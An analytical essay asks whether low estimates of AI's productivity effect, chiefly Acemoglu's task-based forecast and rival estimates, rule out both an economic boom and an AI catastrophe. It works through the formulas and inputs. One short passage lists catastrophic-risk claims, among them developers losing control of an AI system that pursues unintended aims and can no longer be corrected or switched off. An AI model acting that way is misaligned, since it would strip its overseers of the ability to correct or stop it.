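# Modest forecasts of AI productivity as an argument against both boom and doom

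## The argument and the economics it uses

Economists disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic output. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, has made one of the best-known low estimates, a total gain of 1 to 1.5 percent over a decade. He was still giving those figures in June 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). A modest forecast, like his, puts AI's contribution to annual productivity growth at 0.1 to a few tenths of a percentage point.

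Commentators have turned modest forecasts against two predictions at once. One is that AI will make the economy boom as it never has before. The other is that AI will cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. If the technology is going to add one percent to output, the thought goes, it can hardly be about to remake the world or to end it. This is the dismissal argument. Written out, it has four steps:

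1. Careful estimates of AI's effect on productivity are small.
2. So there will be no boom.
3. A catastrophe would need the same powerful AI that a boom needs.
4. So there will be no catastrophe either.

As it stands, step 4 does not follow. Even if a boom and a catastrophe both need powerful AI, the absence of a boom does not show that powerful AI does not exist. Regulation or slow adoption could be holding the boom back, in which case a catastrophe is still possible. The argument needs a stronger premise, that any AI powerful enough for a catastrophe would also produce a boom. People easily confuse this with the claim that a boom needs powerful AI. Acemoglu was making the latter claim when he told Lichtenberg that really large productivity gains would require "something close to AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do essentially all the mental work that people do.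 His remark leaves open whether AGI would produce a boom.

Acemoglu (2024) also limits his forecast to the next decade, because he thinks AI's effects in that period must come mostly from existing technologies and improvements to them. He thinks nobody can say with confidence what the technology will be doing two or three decades from now. So even a repaired argument that starts from his number covers only about ten years.

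### What the numbers measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Labour productivity is output divided by the hours people worked to produce it. Total factor productivity (TFP) divides output by labour and capital combined, so it captures the part of growth that extra workers and machines do not explain. If a bakery buys a second oven and its three bakers make more bread in the same hours, labour productivity rises. TFP may not rise, because the bakery is also using more capital. It would rise if the same bakers found a way to get more bread out of the same oven.

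Labour productivity and TFP can grow at different rates. Fortune (2026) reported solid recent gains in US labour productivity but weak TFP, although Syverson (2026), a productivity economist at the University of Chicago, sees the same recent pattern in both. Acemoglu similarly forecasts a total gain over ten years of about 0.55 percent in TFP but 1 to 1.5 percent in GDP, because GDP also reflects the extra capital that firms install.

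It matters a good deal whether a technology raises the level of output once or permanently raises its growth rate. After a one-off rise, the economy is somewhat larger but grows at its old pace. A higher growth rate compounds, so the gap widens every year. Each economy in the table starts at 100.

| Path | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 121.9 | 181.1 |
| 2 percent a year, plus 1 percent in total during the first decade | 123.1 | 182.9 |
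| 2 percent a year, plus 7 percent in total during the first decade | 130.4 | 193.8 |
| 3 percent a year | 134.4 | 242.7 |
| 30 percent a year | 1,379 | about 262,000 |

Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year makes an economy about 22 percent larger after a decade. If AI adds a total of 1 percent over that decade, the economy is about 23 percent larger instead. The whole effect is that people reach a given level of income about six months earlier.

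The 2 percent baseline comes from history. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) summarises work by the growth economist Charles Jones, who points out that US income per person has grown at roughly that rate since 1870, through electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. None of these visibly changed the long-run rate. This is good evidence for steps 1 and 2, because it suggests that even a great invention may only keep growth where it was. But it is a problem for step 3, because electricity transformed factories and cities without changing the growth rate. A steady rate is therefore poor evidence that nothing important has happened.

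### What counts as a boom

The predictions that modest forecasters argue against vary widely in size. Goldman Sachs' *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent* put the gain at almost $7 trillion, with productivity growth rising by 1.5 percentage points over ten years. The bank's original 2023 report is more careful than that headline. In it, Hatzius, Briggs and Kodnani apply the 1.5 points to US labour productivity, over a ten-year period that begins only after widespread adoption, and write that AI could "eventually" raise annual world GDP by 7 percent. Acemoglu's forecast covers a decade that has already begun, so the two forecasts need not describe the same ten years and conflict less than they seem to.

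Past productivity growth also makes a 7 percent gain look less unusual. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. Syverson calculates that this acceleration, if it lasted a decade, would by itself leave GDP per head 7 percent higher than otherwise. He calls that substantial but hardly unprecedented, since productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004.

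*The economic potential of generative AI*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, values 63 business uses of the technology at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It estimates that generative AI could enable labour productivity growth of 0.1 to 0.6 percent a year through 2040, and that automation using generative AI and all other technologies could add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year. The report can therefore be cited for either a modest forecast (0.1) or an optimistic one (3.4).

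Step 2 is much safer when "boom" means explosive growth than when it means a good decade. Rinehart (2024), in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction*, follows the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in defining explosive growth as an order of magnitude above historical rates, or about 30 percent a year for the whole world. At that pace, output doubles in under three years and grows almost fourteenfold in ten. A forecast of a one percent gain over ten years is smaller than Goldman Sachs's by a factor of seven and smaller than the gain from explosive growth by a factor of about a thousand.

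### Two meanings of doom

"Doom" is more ambiguous than "boom", because some writers use it for mass unemployment and others for catastrophe. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* tells investors that a survey of economists and AI insiders points to neither utopia nor "apocalypse", where "apocalypse" means mass unemployment. A reader who remembers only the headline could easily think the survey was about extinction.

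Low forecasts of productivity growth come close to directly refuting the fear that AI will eliminate many jobs. If machines take over a tenth of all working hours and output holds steady, output per remaining hour rises by about 11 percent. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, does a similar calculation with an MIT estimate that AI could automate 11.7 percent of the labour market, and gets about 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year over a decade. Someone who expects only 0.1 points a year cannot also expect AI to eliminate a large share of jobs in that time.

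The calculation works for labour productivity but not for TFP, which can stay nearly flat while machines replace many workers if the machines cost almost as much as the workers did. Acemoglu similarly told Lichtenberg that automation can spread widely and still yield little if the savings are small. In *Rebalancing AI*, Acemoglu and Johnson (2023) expect AI to raise growth modestly at best in the medium term, but they still name greater inequality within industrial countries as its likely first effect.

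No such accounting connects GDP with catastrophe. Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI leads to mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman and many other prominent figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction beside pandemics and nuclear war. The claims behind such warnings are of four kinds:

- People may misuse AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by designing a pathogen with its help.
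- Developers may lose control of an AI system that pursues aims they never intended and that they can no longer correct or switch off.
- Humans may gradually lose their place in economic and political life, as institutions come to run on AI and stop needing them.
- A small group may use AI to gather power that nobody else can check or take back.

Slow growth is stronger evidence against some of these than others. Gradual displacement presupposes that AI does most of the economy's work, which would be hard to reconcile with a one percent gain. A pathogen would not require AI to have affected GDP first. Some sceptics accept some items on the list and reject others. El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites lagging revenues and an investment bubble against the idea that superintelligence is near, but counts job displacement and the concentration of power among the harms already under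 way.

### Who argues this way

Few authors take all four steps. In *The Biggest AI Risk Is Foolish, Fear-Driven Policies*, published in April 2026, the Wall Street Journal columnist Jason Riley cited Acemoglu's estimate that AI will profitably automate about 5 percent of tasks and add about 1 percent to output. Riley opposes redistribution and heavy regulation. He responds to fears about white-collar jobs by saying that America has added about 3 million of them since late 2022, and he calls basic income programmes a solution in search of a problem. His argument is about job loss, and it gives no reason to think that an AI system could not help someone make a weapon.

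ITIF rejects the boom, mass unemployment and extinction, but for separate reasons. Robert Atkinson, then its president, told the US Senate in a 2023 statement that ITIF expected no drastic structural change in the economy or in labour markets. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Turn Out to Be a Dream Killer?*, Atkinson (2026) allowed that AI might, with luck, lift yearly productivity growth from 1.5 to 3 percent, and accused "AI job-doomers" of assuming that the amount of work is fixed. That piece covers only jobs. David Moschella addresses extinction in ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement. He sorts the worries about AI into twelve categories, with lost jobs first and rogue systems last, and answers them one at a time. He mentions the productivity slump under jobs, as a reason to welcome automation. He dismisses rogue AI as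 science fiction with little evidence behind it, and uses no growth figure in that argument.

In an essay published by the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart rejects only the boom. He argues that explosive growth is unlikely because it would require businesses and consumers to adapt immediately and data centres to need no time for permits. Yet he expects AGI within his lifetime. Because he foresees very powerful AI without explosive growth, his position is a counterexample to the stronger premise that the dismissal argument needs. He thinks that people will "muddle through", but he does not derive this from a productivity estimate.

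Other writers come nearer to the full argument. Amar Bhidé, a Columbia professor, wrote in *The Boring Truth About AI* (Project Syndicate, 2024) that the technology warrants "neither euphoria nor panic" about existential risk. He reasons from the slow, scattered development of steam engines, computers and vaccines, and gives no estimate of AI's effect on GDP. *Russell's Teapot*, a harsher essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking in 2026, groups mass unemployment, human extinction and limitless abundance together as unfalsifiable hype from company bosses, and predicts that AI's net effect on productivity will be small. But its case against superintelligence rests on supposed technical limits of language models, and the small productivity number appears later, under a different heading.

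Arjun Ramani, a correspondent at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, put step 3 most clearly in their 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. They list clumsy robots, knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation in housing, energy, transport and health care as obstacles to an economic transformation. They then write that scenarios in which AI becomes an uncontrollable threat "must clear the same difficult hurdles an economic transformation must." Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who regard AI as a "normal technology", have since made a related but fuller case.

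This version repairs the logic, since if a catastrophe requires everything that a boom requires, no boom means no catastrophe. But the premise is now very strong. Clumsy robots would plausibly hamper a rogue system as much as they hamper a builder, but it is much harder to see why such a system would have to wait for planning permission. Ramani and Wang also define transformative AI by its observed economic impact, and the argument depends partly on that definition. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, hold that the question whether AI will transform society comes before the question whether it will help or harm. That seems right if "transform" has its everyday sense. If it means "raise GDP growth", an AI that does great harm without affecting growth is excluded before anyone has considered it. Ramani and Wang's own claims are weaker than those in the dismissal argument.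 They say explicitly that they have not ruled out explosive growth, and they conclude that bias and misuse are the more pressing harms.

Acemoglu does not draw the conclusion either. In the interview with Lichtenberg he called for global governance of AI and for China and the United States to cooperate on safety rules. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel went further in 2024, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*. He accepted that AI had had almost no visible effect on the productivity statistics but still believed it was dangerous in the long run, so he thought the technology was a bad trade. One reader commented that AI could hardly pose a serious risk of doom without being very good at something economically useful, such as coding. This is the most natural form of step 3, and it has force. But coding is a poor example, because software spending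 makes up only about 2 percent of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist's summary, so AI could become extraordinarily good at coding and still raise GDP rather little.

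## How a task-based model arrives at a small number

Most modest forecasts extend this reasoning about software to every kind of work. Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024) gave the version that later forecasters have borrowed, corrected or attacked. Its task-based model treats production as a set of tasks that people or machines perform, and describes what changes when machines take over some of them.

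### From single tasks to the whole economy

The economy in the model makes one final good. Making it requires a long series of tasks, such as answering a customer's query, drafting a contract or welding a joint. If y(z) is the amount of task z that firms carry out, then

y(z) = a(z) · l(z) + b(z) · k(z)

where l(z) and k(z) are the labour and capital that firms use on the task, and a(z) and b(z) are how productive each of them is there. Capital includes software. The two terms simply add up, so within a task a machine can fully replace a person, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, replacement is harder, because extra welding cannot make up for a contract that nobody has drafted. Total output Y therefore combines the tasks through a further number, the elasticity of substitution σ:

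Y = [ Σ y(z)^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

A high σ means that more of one task's output can easily make up for less of another's. When σ is below one, every task is needed.

AI can automate some tasks by raising b(z) enough that firms switch from people to machines. It can also raise a(z), so that a worker with an AI assistant gets more done, which Acemoglu calls task complementarity. Both changes lower the cost of the task.

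Suppose that the economy spends $1,000 on making the final good, and that $46 of this pays for tasks that AI makes 14.4 percent cheaper. The same output now costs $6.62 less. Total cost has fallen by 0.66 percent, so the same workers and machines can make about 0.66 percent more. In general, if s(z) is a task's share of total cost and π(z) is the proportional saving in that task, the fall in total cost is the sum of s(z) · π(z) over all tasks. Unaffected tasks contribute nothing to the sum. What remains is the affected tasks' share of the economy multiplied by their average saving, and because TFP is output per combined unit of labour and capital, the fall in cost is also the rise in TFP:

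TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving in those tasks

This is a version of economist Charles Hulten's theorem. Under the theorem, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the gain times that part's share of output.

Firms will rearrange production to make more use of whatever has become cheaper, but when the change is small, this adds little to the gain the formula gives. Firms in a competitive market had already chosen the cheapest mix of tasks before AI, so a slight shift from one task to another would have saved them almost nothing. The extra gain from rearranging grows with the square of the saving, so it is tiny when the saving is small. This is also why σ drops out of the formula. A forecaster needs only two numbers, and nearly all the disagreement among forecasters is about those two.

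### Where the two numbers come from

Acemoglu calculates the share of affected tasks from two studies. In the first, Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania, went through the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks and rated, with help from the AI model GPT-4, how much of each task AI could perform. Acemoglu sums these ratings by occupation, weights each occupation by its share of total US wages, and finds that 20 percent of labour tasks are exposed to AI. Exposure means only that AI could do the task or help with it, so Acemoglu uses a second study to estimate how often automation would be worth the cost. In that study, Svanberg and colleagues compared the costs and benefits of automating tasks that involve computer vision, the analysis of images by machine, and found that the benefits exceeded the costs in 23 percent of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu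 applies that rate to the 20 percent of tasks exposed to AI, which puts the share of affected tasks at 4.6 percent.

The saving comes from experiments on people at work. Noy and Zhang found a gain of about 40 percent when professionals used ChatGPT for writing tasks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found one of 14 percent among customer service agents with an AI assistant. The average is 27 percent. But that is a saving on labour, and firms also pay for offices, computers and other capital. Acemoglu adjusts for this with the share of labour in each industry's costs, which brings the overall saving down to 14.4 percent. The whole calculation is then

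0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over ten years, well under a tenth of a percentage point a year.

Many accounts instead give 0.7 percent, the figure in the April 2024 draft. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reproduced that draft's abstract, with an upper bound of 0.71 percent. The difference between the draft and the published version is minor and seems to come from the labour share. A share of 0.57, which other economists quote from Acemoglu's work, turns 27 percent into 15.4 percent and yields 0.71 percent, while the 14.4 percent in the published version implies a share nearer 0.53.

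Acemoglu treats 0.66 percent as a ceiling. He argues that the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is easy to measure. It is soon obvious whether a customer's problem has gone away, but the right treatment for a lingering cough depends on the patient, and it may be unclear for months whether the doctor chose well. An AI system that learns such work by copying doctors will do about as well as the average doctor. He estimates that at most 73 percent of the exposed tasks are easy, and supposes that the gains in the hard ones are a quarter as large. The average gain is then 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25, or about 80 percent of what it was, and the TFP gain falls to 0.53 percent. He calls these assumptions speculative. The quarter in particular is a guess, but it makes little difference, since even zero gains in the hard tasks would leave 0.48 percent.

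The gain in GDP is larger than the TFP gain and depends on how much extra capital firms install. If the capital stock grows only in proportion to the TFP gain, GDP is 0.93 to 1.16 percent higher after ten years, with the lower figure allowing for hard tasks. If AI sets off an investment boom like those that accompanied earlier automation, the range is 1.4 to 1.56 percent. The "one percent" in newspaper columns comes from these GDP figures. Acemoglu thinks the TFP figure better measures how much people gain, because they consume less in the meantime to fund the extra capital.

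### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu lists four ways in which AI could raise productivity and puts numbers on two of them, automation and task complementarity. He leaves out what he calls the deepening of automation, in which machines get better at tasks they already perform, and most new tasks, a category that includes new products and new ways of organising a business. He does make a rough calculation for harmful new tasks, such as manipulative advertising, which can add to GDP while making people worse off. He also sets aside the possibility that AI changes science itself. He mentions protein folding and the discovery of new crystals, but thinks advances on that scale are unlikely to matter within ten years.

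The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok focuses on these omissions in his reply, *Contra Acemoglu on AI* (2024). He objects that Acemoglu names the channels through which AI might increase growth the most, then leaves them out with little argument.

The objection about deepening seems right. Acemoglu omits deepening because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over, and the exposure data support this. But once AI has taken over a task, every later and cheaper model deepens that automation, which could add a good deal to productivity over ten years. Acemoglu's saving of 27 percent comes from tools in use by 2023, and his main calculation applies it to the whole decade.

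Acemoglu has a better defence for leaving out new tasks. Their value is very hard to measure in advance, and he believes that technology companies care more about automation and making money from personal data than about tools that would give electricians or nurses new things to do. He may well be right about the companies, but this is a judgement about business strategy in 2024, and the model provides no evidence for it. He acknowledges this when he writes that "much bigger gains" are available from generative AI if the industry changes direction.

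Science is the hardest omission to assess. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, partly support Acemoglu's caution, noting that somebody still has to test millions of candidate materials in a laboratory. But they also explain that cheaper tasks raise only the level of output, whereas a faster flow of ideas could raise the growth rate permanently. They also leave this effect out of their own figures, because they cannot say how large it is or when it would arrive.

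### Why other economists get larger numbers

Several teams have used the same formula, or one very close to it, and reached larger results, in some cases ten times as large or more. The table lists each team's inputs.

| Estimate | Tasks AI could affect | Share put to use | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | TFP 0.66% higher after ten years |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 40% | 23%, phased in | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | TFP 1.5% higher by 2035 |
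| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | TFP growth up 0.68 points a year |
| OECD, for the US and UK | 10–80%, by sector | about 30–60% of firms by 2034 | 30% of all costs | Labour productivity growth up 0.4–1.3 points a year |
| Anthropic | Tasks seen in Claude conversations | All of them | About 80% of working time | Labour productivity growth up 1.8 points a year |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, stays closest to Acemoglu. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, uses the same formula, the same 23 percent and the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, yet finds twice as much exposure because he treats one category of the ratings differently. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories, the middle one for tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent.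 They also gave each category a score to make comparison with other data easier, and the middle category got 0.5. According to Arnon, Acemoglu read that score as meaning that AI could do 50 percent of the work. Acemoglu counted only tasks of which AI could do more than half, so he left out the entire category.

Arnon follows the original definitions and has the stronger case. With 40 percent in place of 20 and everything else unchanged, Acemoglu's formula gives 1.3 percent over ten years. Tasks that AI can only partly do may bring smaller savings, and Arnon allows for this by giving the middle category a weight of 70 percent.

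Arnon adds a timetable based on how earlier technologies, such as personal computers and the internet, spread through workplaces. Arnon projects that AI's contribution to annual TFP growth will rise from 0.01 percentage points in 2025 to a peak of about 0.2 in the early 2030s and then fade. By 2075 the economy is 3.7 percent larger than it would be without AI, but it grows at nearly its old rate. The US Congressional Budget Office has a similar estimate. Its February 2026 outlook adds 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth because of AI, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

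Aghion and Bunel change three inputs at once. Secondary sources often get their result wrong. A table in Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), for instance, gives it as 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. In the paper itself the central estimate is 0.68 points of TFP growth a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. It comes from

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

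or 6.8 percent over ten years, about ten times Acemoglu's total.

Tripling the exposure accounts for the largest part of that gap, but it has the weakest support of the changes. Aghion and Bunel cite two studies that rate individual tasks and find exposure of 18.5 and 19.9 percent. They take their 60 percent from a third study, which starts from the abilities that jobs require. To use it, they have to assume that its share of tasks is also a share of GDP.

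Their criticism of the 23 percent is much stronger. Svanberg and colleagues obtained that figure for computer vision at current costs, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as one estimate of the recent trend suggests, about half of the exposed tasks become worth automating within a decade. If they fall by 50 percent a year, the share reaches about 80 percent. Acemoglu considered cheaper chips and reported that the ten-year total would still be only around 0.9 percent. Replacing the 23 percent in his formula with Aghion and Bunel's 50 percent share gives 1.44 percent.

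The saving of 40 percent is harder to judge. Aghion and Bunel include an experiment that Acemoglu left out of his main estimate as too narrow, in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 56 percent faster. They also point out that the customer service agents' gain grew from 14 percent in the first month to 25 percent or more once the agents were used to the tool.

If we accept only the two best-supported corrections, Arnon's for exposure and Aghion and Bunel's for profitability, and keep Acemoglu's estimate of savings, the result is 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over ten years. That is more than four times Acemoglu's figure but still modest, at just under 0.3 points a year. Step 1 of the dismissal argument therefore still holds with these corrections, as long as savings stay near the levels measured in the early experiments.

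In *Miracle or Myth*, the OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) put AI's contribution at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of annual TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points of labour productivity growth. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the method to seven countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. They start from a 30 percent gain, close to Acemoglu's 27, but do not scale it down by labour's share of costs. They reason that someone who finishes a task sooner also uses the desk and the computer for less time, so the full gain counts as TFP. This decision doubles the saving relative to Acemoglu's 14.4 percent. It is reasonable for a consultant's office but less so for a firm whose equipment stands idle once the work is finished.

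Their other departure is to estimate adoption instead of profitability. They project the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034 if it spreads slowly, like electricity, at a medium pace, like computers and the internet, or fast, like mobile phones. The projected share is 30 to about 60 percent in the United States and Britain, but 15 to 50 percent in France, Italy and Japan. Countries also differ in what they produce. Finance, telecommunications, professional services and similar sectors make up about a quarter of the US economy but only about 15 percent of Japan's or Italy's, and the projected productivity gain for those two countries is 0.2 to 0.8 points a year.

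Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7 percent gain starts from a broader measure of the work AI could do. Hatzius and colleagues estimated that generative AI could technically take over as much as a quarter of current work, whereas Acemoglu's 4.6 percent includes only work that would be profitable to automate. At Acemoglu's cost saving of 14.4 percent, AI would have to affect almost half of all tasks to produce a 7 percent gain.

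Aghion and Bunel also made a second estimate that does not use tasks. Labour productivity growth in Europe rose by 1.3 points a year when electricity spread through its factories, and in the United States by 0.8 points during the computer and internet boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. If AI does as well, it will add between 0.8 and 1.3 points. The historical figures do not directly confirm their 0.68, because they measure labour productivity, which usually rises by more than TFP. Their advantage over the formula is that they include everything electricity and computers made possible, such as new products and reorganised factories. But using them requires assuming that AI resembles those two technologies, which is much of what the dispute is about.

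### Estimates from real usage

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has tried to replace the early experiments with records of actual use. Its *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with it. Claude estimated that the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and put the time saved at about 80 percent. The researchers matched the conversations to the same government catalogue of tasks, weighted each task by its share of working time and wages, and counted tasks that did not appear in the sample as unchanged. Assuming that the whole economy adopts current models over ten years, they estimated 1.8 points of extra labour productivity growth a year, or 1.1 points of TFP growth.

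That is about sixteen times Acemoglu's figure, and most of the gap comes from the time saved per task. A worker who saves 80 percent of the time on a task is five times as fast. Anthropic's researchers use the natural logarithm of five, about 1.6, where Acemoglu uses 0.27. Dividing their ten-year gain of about 18 percent by 1.6 suggests that the affected tasks account for roughly 11 percent of all wages, fairly close to Arnon's share of just under 10 percent.

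Much depends on an AI model's guess about how much time it saved. The researchers tested Claude's guesses on 1,000 software tasks with known completion times. The guesses had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is respectable, but it shows only how well Claude can judge the length of a task, and is little evidence of how much time people save. Controlled trials have mostly found much smaller savings, of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and one found a loss. Conversations also leave out the time people later spend checking and fixing the model's output.

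In January 2026 Anthropic published a revision that addresses part of this criticism. Multiplying each time saving by Claude's estimated success rate on the task lowers the gain from 1.8 to 1.2 points a year, or to 1.0 for businesses that connect to the model through their own software. If tasks within a job are poor substitutes for each other (σ = 0.5), the unadjusted gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9. More worryingly, the estimate depends heavily on which tasks are counted. The researchers had included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a sample of a million conversations, a threshold they chose because it reproduced their earlier figure. According to a note in the same report, the estimate rose to about 5 points a year when they included every task that appeared at least 15 times. Because changing the threshold can nearly triple the estimate, the 1.8 deserves no more trust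 than the 0.07 at the other extreme.

Acemoglu, Arnon, Aghion and Bunel, and Anthropic all leave out AI's effect on scientific discovery, and this shared omission may matter more than their differences. Because of it, their figures cannot count as separate pieces of evidence that the effect will be small.

### What happens when the changes are large

The formula gives different results with other inputs, as two hypothetical cases show. If AI affected 10 percent of tasks at Acemoglu's saving of 14.4 percent, the gain would be 1.44 percent. If it affected all of his exposed tasks, 20 percent of the total, and halved their cost, the gain would be 10 percent. Both cases involve only the kinds of tasks that Acemoglu already counts as exposed.

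With savings this large, however, the formula becomes unreliable. It multiplies the saving by the affected tasks' initial share of the economy, but a big change in costs also changes that share. If tasks substitute easily for one another, firms shift production towards those that have become cheaper, and the gain exceeds the formula's estimate. Firms cannot make this shift if they need the tasks in fixed proportions. The table compares the formula with exact results for a simple economy like the one described above.

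| Tasks affected and saving | Formula | Exact gain, fixed proportions | Exact gain, σ = 1 | Exact gain, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% of tasks, 14.4% cheaper | 0.66% | 0.67% | 0.72% | 0.77% |
| 10% of tasks, 14.4% cheaper | 1.44% | 1.46% | 1.57% | 1.68% |
| 20% of tasks, 50% cheaper | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% of tasks, 90% cheaper | 18% | 22% | 58% | 180% |

How the tasks fit together hardly matters in the first row, so Acemoglu was justified in ignoring the question, but the result in the last row depends almost entirely on it. The simple formula also underestimates the gains in every row.

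The formula can never yield a gain above 100 percent, because no task can become more than 100 percent cheaper and AI cannot affect more than 100 percent of tasks. Explosive growth would bring an almost fourteenfold rise in a decade, which no inputs to the formula could produce. A small result is therefore no evidence against explosive growth. Acemoglu writes that revolutionary effects "cannot be completely ruled out", that there has been no sign of them, and that his paper does not address them.

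His remark to Lichtenberg in 2026, that really large productivity gains would take something close to AGI, fits this well and also answers some of his critics. Automation alone can produce a very large gain only if AI makes a large share of all tasks much cheaper, and an AI that can do this is not far from one that can do essentially all mental work. Anyone who expects a boom from automation must therefore also expect very capable AI, because small changes to the 23 percent would not produce one. The remark does not answer Tabarrok's complaint about new tasks and science, where large gains might come from AI that is brilliant at a few things.

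Acemoglu's estimate follows almost by arithmetic from its assumptions. If AI affects about 5 percent of tasks in the next ten years and makes them about 14 percent cheaper, and nothing important happens through the channels he left out, the productivity gain is roughly two-thirds of a percent. Someone who thinks AI will do most office work by 2034 disagrees with the inputs, not with Hulten's theorem. One of those inputs, the 5 percent of tasks that Riley cited in the Wall Street Journal, comes from ratings of what AI might do and a study of what computer vision cost at the time. Neither was meant to measure how capable AI can become.

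## Why very capable AI could still raise growth slowly

Acemoglu's forecast is small because he expects AI to change only a small part of the economy. Other economists expect growth to stay slow for decades even if AI becomes superb at a large part of the economy. They argue that production has weak links, tasks that improve slowly and limit total output because other tasks cannot replace them. The textbook example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal turned brittle in the cold. Better engines would not have prevented the accident. According to Conversable Economist, it partly inspired Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of economic development, named after the seal.

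Charles Jones has done much to apply the idea to AI. He expects AI to raise growth slowly, even though he thinks it will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can do a huge calculation in an instant, but somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. In slides for a May 2026 talk, Jones gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, yet there are now more radiologists than before, at higher pay, because reading scans is only part of their job.

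Deciding what to calculate is also mental work, so AI may take that over too. The lasting weak links are more likely to be physical or social.

### Unlimited output in some tasks

The formula for total output in Acemoglu's model also works here, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ equals −1, and the formula becomes a sum of reciprocals:

1/Y = 1/y₁ + 1/y₂ + 1/y₃ + …

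Suppose an economy has only two tasks and carries out two units of each. Then 1/Y = 1/2 + 1/2, so output, Y, is 1. Now suppose AI makes the first task free and unlimited. Its term in the sum falls to zero, so 1/Y = 1/2 and output doubles to 2. Output won't rise further until someone finds a way to do more of the second task.

The general case takes one more step. In a competitive market with σ at 0.5, a task's share of the value of output is Y/y. Perfecting tasks with a combined share s therefore removes s/Y from the sum of reciprocals and leaves (1 − s)/Y. Turned upside down, this gives

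new output = old output × 1/(1 − s)

For software, at 2 percent of GDP, the factor is 1/0.98, so free and unlimited software would make the economy about 2 percent richer.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) extends the result to other values of σ. Output rises by a factor of [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table uses this formula to give GDP as a multiple of its old level in four cases.

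| Tasks that AI perfects | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work, at a third of GDP | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Cognitive work, at half of GDP | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Every result is finite, although some are enormous. Perfecting a single task makes output infinite only when σ reaches one, at which point no task is essential.

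The rows on cognitive work matter most here. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer. With their preferred σ of 0.3, they report that AI with infinite productivity in all such work would raise GDP by only 18 percent (the exact result is nearer 19). According to Conversable Economist's summary of Jones's essay, AI that replaced all cognitive labour, taken as half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives that figure if σ is 0.2, the value in the draft discussed in Bayesian Investor's critical blog post, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). The two results agree only because the second calculation's larger share for cognitive work offsets its lower σ.

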